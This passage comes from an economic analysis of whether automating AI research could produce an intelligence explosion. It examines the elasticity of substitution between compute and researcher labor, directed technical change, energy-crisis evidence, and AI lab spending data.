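Raising labor alone tenfold less than doubles the pace of research. If B also rises tenfold, the pace rises tenfold on the same chips. An observer who counts researchers and chips but overlooks B would conclude that labor had replaced compute, although σ is still 0.5 and there is still a ceiling.

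This mistake can make a forecast far too high. Suppose labor rises tenfold and B rises threefold, so the pace of research is 4.6 times the original. An observer who assumes that B stayed at 1 and α at 0.5 would calculate a σ of 2.6. That observer would then predict that a thousandfold rise in labor would bring research to about 330 times its original pace. If B stayed at 3, the actual pace would be 6 times the original.

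B can also remove the ceiling if it never stops rising. When B and L grow at the same rate, output grows at that rate whatever σ is, because doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output. So a forecaster who expects a low σ still needs to estimate how fast B will rise.

### Why the usual data can't separate them

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that even a complete record of one economy's inputs, outputs and prices cannot resolve this confusion without further assumptions about technical change. A different production function, with any other σ at the observed points, could have generated the same record.

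An invented example shows why. Over some period, a laboratory's labor rises tenfold, its chips stay the same, its output rises twentyfold, and compute's share of research spending rises from 50 to 60 percent. Labor and compute may both have become more efficient. The economist must then determine three unknowns, σ and the two efficiencies, from only two facts, the change in output and the change in spending shares. Every row of the following table fits both facts exactly.

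| Assumed σ | Rise in compute's efficiency | Rise in labor's efficiency | Effect of another tenfold rise in labor | Effect of unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×16.7 | ×2.5 | ×1.6 | ×1.7 |
| 0.85 | ×7.1 | ×7.1 | ×2.3 | ×18 |
| 2 | ×28.8 | ×1.3 | ×3.5 | no limit |

The last two columns show what would happen to output if the efficiencies then stopped changing. The past is identical in every row, but unlimited labor would either add 70 percent to output or raise it without limit, depending on the row.

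An economist can get a single answer by assuming, for example, that both efficiencies rose equally, which leaves only the middle row possible. But the answer then depends on the assumption, as it has in studies of the US economy. Oberfield and Raval mention a 1976 study that assumed technical change favored neither input and found a σ of 1. Later studies that allowed technical change to favor one input found values between 0.5 and 0.9.

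Another solution is to find price changes unrelated to the direction of technical change. If wages rise for an unrelated reason, researchers can infer σ from how the input mix responds. Whitfill and Wu try to do this with their local wage check. However, if local pay rose steadily over the same decade that algorithms improved, their check can't separate the effect of wages from the effect of better algorithms.

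In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) recovered both σ and the direction of technical change from simulated data under some conditions, disputing the view that economists can never estimate the two together. Estimating the production function jointly with the equations for cost-minimizing purchases worked better than using one equation alone. Oberfield and Raval are more pessimistic, concluding from the same study that the true σ is hard to find even with strong assumptions about technical change.

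Real data have given mixed results. Stewart and Li (*Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*) applied a joint method to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012. They could reject a σ of exactly 1, but several sets of values were local best fits, and the data did not clearly determine σ or the direction of technical change. They conclude that their results illustrate the 1978 theorem instead of overcoming it.

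AI research is a harder case than Canada because the joint method needs output data, which Whitfill and Wu did not have. Their figures also cover a decade in which algorithms improved very quickly.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

Davidson argues in his Forethought article that research input should be counted in experiments rather than chips. On that measure, both labor and experiments would grow during a software intelligence explosion if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

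Davidson concludes that forecasters should either raise ρ or keep ρ and replace compute with the number of experiments. The two options give different forecasts. Raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 lifts the ceiling from 5.7 to 32 times today's pace, whether or not algorithms ever improve. If ρ stays at −0.4 and experiments are the input, the ceiling is still 5.7 today and reaches 57 only once an experiment takes a tenth of the compute it takes now. The second option fits his argument better, because the argument is about a rise in B.

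A reader of Whitfill and Wu's forum post put the same idea into their model. In the original version, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers that the laboratory can run but not the number of experiments. The reader let algorithmic quality, A, multiply both. With the exponent λ from the original model, and with human researchers left out, the equation is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(AK, AI)^λ

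where I is inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. If A doubles, both inputs double, so research effort doubles as well. A can therefore move outside the function:

dA/dt = θ · A^(φ+λ) · F(K, I)^λ

K and I are fixed, so growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. In the first section's example, where φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8, growth was explosive only if σ was above 1. Here the same values make φ + λ equal to 1.2, so growth is explosive for every σ.

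The reader effectively set λ to 1 and concluded that any φ above zero would be enough for an explosion, even with σ below 1. The explosion would no longer require φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu had found implausible. Whitfill accepted the point, provided that the same algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for both AI researchers and experiments.

### Separate efficiencies for thinking and experimenting

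Other readers doubted that condition. AI researchers use compute mostly for inference, while experiments consist largely of training. Faster text generation lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, but it doesn't reduce the compute that a training experiment needs. One reader expected the efficiency of experiments to improve more slowly than the efficiency of thinking. Another thought equal improvement was a better first guess than no improvement in experiments, especially if a laboratory works on changes that help at both small and large scales. The gap might also narrow if more experiments consisted of generating data, which uses inference.

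Published estimates can't settle this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of the returns to AI research measure training efficiency, and that nobody knows how similar the returns are for inference efficiency. The estimates also come from years when compute grew rapidly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from software.

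The forum discussion therefore moved to a model with two kinds of algorithmic quality. A_exp measures how efficiently the laboratory runs experiments, and A_cog how efficiently it runs AI researchers. Each improves at its own rate:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp·K, A_cog·I)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp·K, A_cog·I)^λ

Whitfill worked out when A_cog would grow explosively, assuming that λ and σ are the same in both equations.

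| Elasticity | Revised condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | both φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are above 1, or φ_cog alone is above 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ_exp + λ or φ_cog + λ is above 1 |

When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits research effort. If thinking improves more slowly, effort grows in proportion to A_cog, and growth in A_cog becomes self-reinforcing when φ_cog + λ is above 1. If experiments improve more slowly, their own growth has to be self-reinforcing, which requires φ_exp + λ above 1. Otherwise, growth in A_cog can be explosive only if φ_cog is above 1, in which case human researchers would have been enough to make it explosive. When σ is above 1, the faster-growing input drives effort, so self-reinforcing growth in one input can also speed up growth in the other.

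Suppose λ is 0.8, φ_cog is 0.4 and φ_exp is 0.1. Then λ + φ_cog is 1.2 for thinking, and λ + φ_exp is 0.9 for experiments. Growth explodes if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1. In the second case, the compute needed for each experiment would keep falling, but at a slowing percentage rate, and experiments would hold back everything else. If φ_exp were 0.3, growth would explode whether σ was above or below 1. Whitfill concluded that σ matters only when some of these loops are strong enough and others aren't, and said that this had changed his view. He also noted that the conditions cover only explosive growth in the strict mathematical sense, and that growth could be faster than exponential without meeting them.

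This weakens the claim that σ decides whether an explosion is possible, but it doesn't make one likely. The values of φ_exp and φ_cog are unknown, and when σ is low they must meet stricter conditions for an explosion to occur.

### A correction to the estimate of σ

If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, Whitfill and Wu also mismeasured the price of compute. They used r, the price of a calculation, but a calculation accomplishes more as algorithms improve, so the price of a unit of useful compute is r/A, where A is algorithmic efficiency. When Whitfill added A to the regression, assuming that it doubles every eight months, the estimate of σ in the compute version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. This is probably the source of the 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's later paper, although they don't explain there how they adjusted compute prices.

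The correction seems to be incomplete. If a unit of useful compute costs r/A, then K units of ordinary compute provide AK useful units. Minimizing costs with F(AK, L) gives

ln(AK/L) = σ ln(wA/r) + constant

Whitfill's equation includes A on the right-hand side but does not adjust K/L on the left for it. The equation therefore accounts for useful compute becoming cheaper but not for laboratories getting more of it.

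The two published estimates are enough for a rough calculation of what the complete correction would do. Suppose that relative prices, compute per researcher and A all grew at steady rates. For the slope to fall from 2.58 to 0.89, relative prices must have grown at about 0.53 times the rate of A. With A on both sides, the estimate is then

(2.58 × 0.53 + 1)/(0.53 + 1) ≈ 1.5

The actual data don't follow smooth trends, so someone would have to rerun the regression to get a reliable figure. But under steady growth, this correction can only move an estimate toward 1, not past it. The compute version would still imply that labor and compute are substitutes, and its data would still have their other weaknesses. The estimate of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence for a ceiling.

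### If only near-frontier experiments count

None of these changes affects the version of the model in which the input is near-frontier experiments. The number of those experiments is

E = xK/T

where T is the compute of the largest training runs and x is the extrapolation factor. Better algorithms make research compute go further, but they do the same for training compute. If both become A times as effective, the number is x·AK/(AT), and A cancels. A test that uses 1 percent of the compute of the largest run still uses 1 percent of it after algorithms have doubled in efficiency. The test produces a better model than before, but so does the largest run.

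With K, T and x fixed, E is fixed too. If σ is below 1, research effort again has a ceiling, and explosive growth again requires φ above 1. The dispute is then about which experiments researchers can learn something useful from, and Cunningham and colleagues regard that question as open.

One reply, from Whitfill, is that a laboratory doesn't have to train more capable models just because it could. It could keep studying models at today's level of capability and train them with less and less compute. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, each experiment would need a tenth of the compute, and the same chips could run ten times as many. Whitfill said he needed to think about this more, and the reader who agreed with him added that it would work "at least for a while".

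Freezing the frontier would at first make AI systems cheaper but no more capable. The reader suggested that a laboratory could build up a huge AI workforce this way and then use it to develop much more capable systems. Another participant found a rapid rise in efficiency plausible but thought a comparable rise in intelligence from software alone was less likely, unless the saved compute went into training and running models.

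Holding capability at today's level also makes it harder to find improvements that depend on scale. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the same experiments would use a thousandth of today's compute, so a laboratory could miss the next idea that, like the Transformer, helps mainly at large scale.

The other reply is to raise x. In his Forethought article, Davidson suggests that laboratories could extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. If x rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the laboratory gets ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips, while the largest model can keep improving. In this version of the model, x works exactly as B does in the formula at the start of this section. A single increase in x raises the ceiling, but the new ceiling will take effect unless x keeps rising.

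How fast would the number of useful experiments have to rise? Suppose that each tenfold improvement in algorithms multiplies it by 10^h. If every experiment becomes cheaper in step with algorithms, h is 1. If only near-frontier experiments count and x is fixed, h is 0. For values in between, experiments are the slower-growing input, so when σ is below 1 the condition for explosive growth is

φ + hλ > 1

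With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, research becomes explosive only if h is above 0.75. This means each tenfold improvement in algorithms would have to bring more than 5.6 times as many useful experiments, through a higher x, a frontier that advances more slowly than it could, or both. If it brought only three times as many, research would speed up but not become explosive.

Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed in both their estimate and their conditions for an explosion. As an example of a fixed x, they describe a world where AI systems extrapolate no better than people, which excludes the improvement Davidson expects from abundant AI labor. But they acknowledge in their conclusion that progress might depend less on compute if laboratories could make good use of smaller experiments.

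If labor itself raises x, σ between labor and experiments can stay constant even as the ceiling on what labor can achieve with a fixed stock of chips disappears. Suppose that σ is always 0.5 and that x rises with the square root of labor, because more researchers can get more out of small runs. With equal weights and the same chips, a hundred times as much labor makes x ten times as high, and research runs at about 18 times its original pace. If x were fixed, research would run at just under twice its original pace. Labor and experiments are still complements, but adding labor can now speed up research without limit.

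## Would abundant AI labor steer research toward compute-saving methods?

A laboratory with more labor than its experiments can use has a good reason to look for methods that save compute, such as better ways to learn from small runs. Economists call this induced or directed technical change. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who suggested in 1932 that inventors look for ways to use less of an input when it becomes more expensive relative to another.

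Hicks's suggestion left a puzzle, because a firm should welcome any invention that lowers its costs, whichever input it saves. Charles Kennedy answered in 1964 that the gain from saving an input depends on the share of its costs the firm spends on that input. If compute makes up 80 percent of a laboratory's research costs and labor the other 20 percent, a method that reduces the compute per result by 1 percent lowers total costs by 0.8 percent, while a 1 percent saving in labor lowers them by only 0.2 percent. Kennedy assumed that a firm can improve the efficiency of one input faster only by improving the other more slowly, and that it picks the combination that lowers costs fastest.

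### Price and market size

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) splits the incentive to develop new methods into two opposing forces. The price effect favors methods that save compute, because abundant labor makes compute relatively expensive. The market size effect favors tools that make each researcher more productive, because there are more researchers to use them.

σ determines which force is stronger. Suppose labor rises by 1 percent relative to compute. The relative price of compute then rises by 1/σ percent. With σ = 0.5, that is 2 percent, so spending on compute rises by about 1 percent relative to spending on labor, and saving compute becomes more rewarding. With σ = 2, the price rises by only half a percent, relative spending on compute falls, and invention turns toward labor. Invention therefore favors the scarce input when σ is below 1 and the abundant one when σ is above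 1.

### How much directed invention raises the elasticity

The long-run effect follows from the CES function with an efficiency for each input, B for compute and M for labor:

Y = [α(BK)^ρ + (1 − α)(ML)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In Acemoglu's basic model, adding one unit to B takes the same research effort however high B already is, and likewise for M. A 1 percent improvement in B is worth compute's share of spending, but it takes more effort when B is high, because 1 percent of a large number is more units. Laboratories therefore stop shifting their effort when relative spending is proportional to relative efficiency:

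rK/(wL) ∝ B/M

Cost minimization also makes relative spending proportional to (BK/ML)^ρ. Setting the two equal gives

B/M ∝ (K/L)^(σ−1), and therefore K/L ∝ (w/r)^(1/(2−σ))

So the long-run elasticity is 1/(2 − σ), as long as the short-run elasticity, σ, is below 2. A σ of 0.4 becomes 0.63, and 0.7 becomes 0.77. León-Ledesma and Satchi's formula for choosing a point on a frontier of methods gives the same values when η is −1. If σ is below 1, the long-run elasticity is higher than σ but still below 1, so labor and compute remain complements.

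The next table shows how this affects the pace of research if compute is fixed, α is 0.5, and a fixed amount of inventive effort keeps B + M equal to 2. Both B and M start at 1.

| Short-run σ | Long-run σ | Labor ×1,000, B and M fixed | Labor ×1,000, B and M rechosen | Ceiling, B and M fixed | Ceiling, B and M rechosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
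| 0.9 | 0.91 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 512 | 1,024 |

The ceiling doubles in every row because a laboratory that shifts all its effort from improving labor to saving compute can at most double B. If compute already takes two thirds of research spending, there is less effort left to redirect, and the ceiling can rise by only half. Redirecting a fixed amount of invention therefore helps only modestly. A much higher ceiling requires more total invention, so that B keeps rising.

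Other versions of the model give a stronger result. Acemoglu also considers the possibility that inventions build on earlier inventions of the same kind. If a parameter δ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly they do, the long-run elasticity becomes

σ_LR = (1 − δσ)/(2 − σ − δ)

For a short-run σ of 0.4, this gives a long-run elasticity of 0.63 when δ is 0, 0.73 when δ is 0.5, and 0.91 when δ is 0.9. When δ is 1, it is exactly 1, whatever the short-run value.

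The case of δ = 1 is essentially Kennedy's model. Gaining another 1 percent of compute efficiency then means giving up the same amount of labor efficiency, however much compute the laboratory has already saved. When compute's share of spending is above its long-run level, the laboratory favors compute-saving methods until the share returns to that level. Spending shares are therefore constant in the long run, as they would be with a σ of 1, so the ceiling disappears. But after a thousandfold rise in labor, B would have to rise a thousandfold relative to M, which would take more than six years even if B tripled relative to M every year.

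No version with δ between 0 and 1 turns complements into substitutes, and only δ = 1 removes the ceiling.

### Energy after the oil shocks

The closest historical parallel is energy, which suddenly became expensive in the 1970s and was hard for firms to replace. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) found very little substitution between fossil energy and other inputs in the United States in the short run, but considerable substitution in the long run.

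The working-paper version, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), covers 1949 to 2009. It treats capital and labor as one combined input and energy as the other. Energy's share of output rose and fell closely with its price, which suggests that firms kept using nearly the same amount of energy when it became more expensive. The researchers therefore set the short-run σ at 0.02 and calculated how efficiently the economy must have used energy to produce the recorded output. Energy efficiency grew by 0.1 percent a year up to 1973 and by 2.54 percent a year afterwards, making it about two and a half times as high by 2009. The efficiency of capital and labor tended to grow more slowly when energy efficiency grew faster, as expected if inventors have to choose which of the two to improve.

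The timing fits directed invention well. But efficiency here is calculated as whatever value makes the formula match the data, and with a σ of 0.02, almost any fall in energy per unit of output is counted as better technology. Part of the fall could come from the growth of services, which may use less energy than manufacturing, though Hassler and colleagues found a similar but somewhat weaker acceleration after 1973 in manufacturing alone. Gradually replacing old equipment with more efficient designs that already existed would also look like invention.

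They forecast that fossil energy's share of output will settle below 10 percent, whereas it would approach 100 percent without directed invention. A stable share implies a long-run σ of 1. However, the stability follows largely from the model, which, like Kennedy's, assumes a trade-off between rates of improvement. The data determine where the share settles but are only weak evidence that it settles at all. Two related models also have low substitution in the short run and higher substitution in the long run. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) applies one to the global economy, and *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey, 2017) uses the other to explain US data that a Cobb–Douglas function can't match.

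Patents show more directly what inventors did. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to significantly more energy-related invention. The data, described in the working paper (Popp 1999), cover 22 technologies. Half are sources of energy, such as solar power, and half are ways of using less, such as recovering waste heat from factories. Popp counted successful applications in these technologies as a percentage of all successful applications by private American inventors, so that a general change in patenting would not distort the result.

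Patent applications in most of the 22 fields jumped during the energy crises and followed the current year's prices more closely than earlier prices, so inventors apparently responded fast. But patenting in most fields peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp interprets this as a sign of diminishing returns, and his measure of how useful older patents were to later inventors suggests the same. If inventors used up the easier ideas within a few years, energy looks less like the case of δ = 1, where saving never gets harder.

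Patents do not show how much energy anyone saved, and the studies that measure savings disagree about the size of the effect:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* | Efficiency of new appliance models over two decades | A quarter to a half of the improvement went with energy prices rising since 1973 |
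| Linn (2006), in *Energy Prices and the Adoption of Energy-Saving Technology* | Energy use of new and existing US factories, 1963–1997 | A 10 percent price rise led new factories to adopt technology that cut their energy demand by 1 percent |
| Popp (1998), in *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption* | Patents and energy use in 13 energy-intensive industries | After a simulated 10 percent energy tax, invention saved much more energy than substitution in the long run, but less in the short run |

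Linn estimates that even a tripling of energy prices would make new factories only about 10 percent more efficient through technology adoption. Popp finds a larger long-run effect because each year's inventions add to a lasting stock of knowledge. Across the range that Newell and colleagues estimate, a large part of the improvement was unrelated to prices. Patent data are therefore good evidence that scarcity changes the direction of invention, but there is much less agreement on whether the change is large enough to remove a bottleneck.

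Energy accounted for only about 3 percent of US output in 1949, so a price shock could multiply the reward for saving it. AI laboratories also have less room for such an increase, because compute already takes 59 to 75 percent of their research spending by Ho and Whitfill's estimate. If the share is two thirds, using 1 percent less compute lowers costs by 0.67 percent today and could never lower them by more than 1 percent, so the incentive can rise by at most half. Laboratories presumably work hard on saving compute now, and abundant AI labor would mainly increase the labor they can put into it.

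### Does an AI laboratory fit the theory?

In one respect, a laboratory should respond more strongly than an economy, because it decides what its researchers work on and can use a new method in its next experiment. The inventor of an energy-saving machine, by contrast, has to sell it to other firms, which may be slow to replace their equipment. A laboratory also doesn't need a patent to benefit, although it loses part of its advantage if the method leaks to competitors.

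AI systems that do research could also switch topics more easily than human specialists. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) studied how individual inventors of clean electricity technologies responded to natural gas prices. They estimate that a price increase equal to the social cost of carbon would raise clean patenting by about a third over the medium run, mostly because inventors already in the field would patent more. Few people seem to enter a new field when prices change. A laboratory that can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher could assign as many as it liked to saving compute, if the system is good at that work.

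But AI labor also runs on chips, which complicates the price effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share may have started very small, but by Kennedy's reasoning, growing spending on AI labor makes reducing the cost of running AI researchers more worthwhile. Invention would turn toward saving on experiments only once AI labor became so cheap that experiments took a growing share of the budget.

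The larger difficulty is that inventing compute-saving methods takes compute. For example, Zhou and colleagues' search for a learning-rate formula used almost as much compute as training their largest model. Such a search is often worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory uses a tenth of its research compute for a year to find a method that halves the compute each experiment needs. It loses a tenth of that year's experiments but can then run twice as many as before, so it makes up the loss in a little over a month.

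Abundant labor speeds up this search only if labor can replace some of the runs it needs. Otherwise, the search takes a year however many AI researchers join it. After the first halving, experiments would need half as much compute, so the search for a second could run twice as many in the same time. If each halving requires three times as many experiments as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. If each requires only one and a half times as many, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Directed invention can therefore lead to accelerating progress even when extra labor contributes nothing to the search, but only if the compute needed per experiment falls faster than the number of experiments needed per halving rises.

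A laboratory might also need a different kind of algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped mostly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of this with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the laboratory gets more compute, and no amount of AI labor spent on improving the same kind of algorithm will help.

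But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if laboratories favored such algorithms only because they were scaling up, a fixed stock of chips might lead them to algorithms that make better use of small runs. Rapid self-improvement would then still be possible, but only through directed technical change. This is plausible, but they leave modeling it to future work, and a lack of past effort to find algorithms suited to small runs doesn't show that they exist.

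### Laboratories that are short of chips

Laboratories that already have few chips could show whether scarcity produces compute-saving methods. Cunningham and colleagues mention that academic laboratories make better use of small training runs "to some extent", but give no figures.

The best-known commercial case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company subject to US export controls on advanced chips. According to its technical report, it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the controls. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data. The scheduling looks like a direct response to the slow connections.

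These methods reduce the compute needed for training runs, including experimental ones, so they count as compute-augmenting progress. They don't show that DeepSeek needed fewer experiments for each discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs, as OpenAI does. They cite similar estimates for the developers of OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. If these developers had responded to scarce compute by replacing experiments with labor, one might expect a smaller share for experiments. This is weak evidence, though, because a developer that reduced compute for experiments and final runs by the same proportion would have the same split.

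DeepSeek's success is also weak evidence about chip-poor laboratories in general, because there are many of them and the ones that failed to find good compute-saving methods attracted no attention. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret, so a count of published methods would exaggerate the difference between DeepSeek and those two companies. A company behind the frontier can also copy ideas that others discovered with far more compute, so the compute it uses itself understates what its results required.

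Laboratories with plenty of chips have also invented compute-saving methods. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI developed μTransfer, which saves compute on the kind of search that large laboratories run most often. This fits Kennedy's theory, which depends on compute's share of spending rather than the number of chips, but it makes comparing rich and poor laboratories a weak test of the theory. The comparison is also weak because researchers who want to train very large models tend to leave academia for companies, while those who like working on efficiency can stay. Academics might therefore produce more compute-saving methods even if scarcity had changed nobody's choice of topic.

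## How did machine learning research change as compute became cheap relative to researchers?

Since about 2012, compute has become far cheaper while researchers have become more expensive. Laboratories have moved from spending mostly on people to spending mostly on compute, and most have not had to adapt to a shortage of chips. This change in relative prices is by far the largest in AI research, so people on both sides of the dispute over σ use it as evidence.

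### Prices and quantities

In late 2013, Amazon rented out Nvidia's K520 graphics processor for $0.65 an hour. In 2024, an H100, a chip about 400 times as fast at peak, rented for around $2 an hour, according to Epoch AI. A dollar therefore bought about 130 times as much calculation, though part of the gain came from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Whitfill and Wu's estimates point to a similar change. Their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 after Whitfill corrected for better algorithms. If prices followed a steady trend, that fall implies that researchers became about 250 times as expensive relative to compute in ten years. Research compute per employee would have grown about fourfold a year, though this figure is less certain because it depends on their one-third assumption about research compute.

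The amount of compute used changed even more than prices did. In 2012, three researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, on two consumer graphics cards in five to six days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the chips' peak speeds, GPT-4.5's training would have taken roughly 200 million to 900 million times as much calculation as AlexNet's.

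Compute and research staff have grown at more similar rates recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's own chips grew at that rate, its compute per employee would have risen by at most about 65 percent a year.

### Where the money goes

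AlexNet's graphics cards cost a few hundred dollars each, so its researchers' time was worth far more than their hardware. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $700 million on salaries. Epoch AI estimated the $5 billion from press reports, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. It does not know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

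OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on final training runs for released models. GPT-4.5 alone accounts for about $400 million of that, taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chip count, training days and prices. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. The table combines their results with staff costs, mostly from a separate Epoch AI breakdown. The last column covers slightly different months for the Chinese companies.

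| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.7 billion (salaries) | 88% | 10% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion (with other costs) | 59% | not known |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 23% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 12% |

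These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than the share of spending shown in the last column.

The figures in Anthropic's row predate its 2026 IPO prospectus, which shows a 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its costs were therefore $12.6 billion, not the $9.7 billion Epoch AI had assumed. A $1.5 billion legal settlement and $1.2 billion of stock compensation explain nearly all of the difference. Counting the stock compensation as pay lowers compute's share to 50 percent.

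Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.9 billion in the same period a year later. Subtracting all compute, partner fees and marketing from operating costs leaves about $0.9 billion for staff and everything else in the first period and $4.9 billion in the second. Research compute's share of these two categories combined fell from a little under 60 percent to about 55 percent, even though spending on it rose fivefold.

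Pay kept up with compute partly because Anthropic's shares became more valuable. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic's stock compensation rose from $286 million to $2.2 billion between the same two half-years, excluding a large class of share awards whose cost the company had yet to record. The value of a share award depends on investors' hopes as well as the researcher's contribution, so the two half-years are poor evidence about σ.

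Spending on compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of this pays for AI coding agents, which do research labor, so from 2026 onwards compute spending is no longer an accurate measure of spending on experiments.

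### What researchers did differently

Before 2012, most image-recognition teams designed features by hand. A typical program counted the edges pointing in each direction within small patches of a picture, and a fairly simple classifier learned to identify objects from those counts. Finding good features took years of skilled work. AlexNet instead learned its features from 1.2 million labeled images. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to learned features.

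Compute clearly replaced labor here, but researchers did not have less to do. They turned to designing networks, and some then tried to automate that too. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network to propose designs for others. Their system trained 12,800 candidate networks on a small image dataset, using 800 graphics processors for 28 days. If an hour on one processor cost 50 cents, the search cost about $270,000, perhaps as much as employing a researcher for a year. The best design had an error rate of 3.65 percent, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable network designed by people.

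Two years later, Hieu Pham and colleagues did a similar search in under 16 hours on one processor. They trained a single large network that contained every candidate design, so the candidates shared weights and did not each need training from scratch. The result was nearly as good as that of another search at Google that had used 500 processors for four days. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random and stopping weak ones early worked at least as well as Pham's method, which meant that much of the compute used in the original search had added very little.

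Architecture search first used an enormous amount of compute to save some labor, and then a few researchers with good ideas cut most of the compute it needed. Chips were getting cheaper at the time, so researchers find compute-saving methods even when falling prices give them less reason to save compute. This is a small-scale example, however, and people designed the Transformer without automated search.

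Scaling laws changed how laboratories plan large models. Teams used to choose a model's size from experience and tune each model separately. Now they train many smaller models, fit a scaling law to the results and use it to estimate the best size for a given budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to derive the Chinchilla rule, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model with about the same compute.

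Those 400 runs replaced human judgment, so in one sense they substituted compute for labor. But they also replaced trial and error at full scale, which no laboratory could afford by then. A single calculation had become cheap while a frontier-sized run had become very expensive, and researchers adapted their methods to both. The main disagreement over what this history implies for σ is about which of those two prices matters.

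### Would a low σ have made one input worthless?

Ryan Greenblatt used this history to object to the CES function in Davidson's Forethought article. He estimates that in the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while labor in frontier research grew by three or maybe four. Allowing for quality and the limits of working in parallel, he thinks effective labor may have grown by only two. If σ were constant and well below 1, growth this uneven should have made one input a severe bottleneck and the other nearly worthless.

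The formula supports him. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weight today, then in 2012, with 10^8 times less compute and 10^3.5 times less labor, the output elasticity of labor was only 0.016. Doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up progress by about 1 percent, and a cost-minimizing laboratory would have spent 98 percent of its research budget on compute, which the AlexNet team plainly did not do. If the weights were equal in 2012 instead, compute would have an output elasticity of 0.016 today, and laboratories would have little reason to buy more of it.

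Greenblatt thinks extra labor would have helped laboratories considerably three or four years before he wrote, even though they had perhaps a hundredth of the compute. In a low-σ model, the ceiling on what labor can achieve rises in proportion to compute, so the hundredfold increase since then should have left room for labor to speed up research more than a hundredfold.

By Greenblatt's figures, effective labor could have grown as fast as compute only if each researcher had become about 30,000 times as productive. A defender of a low σ could attribute that gain to better tools, but a gain that large is hard to believe.

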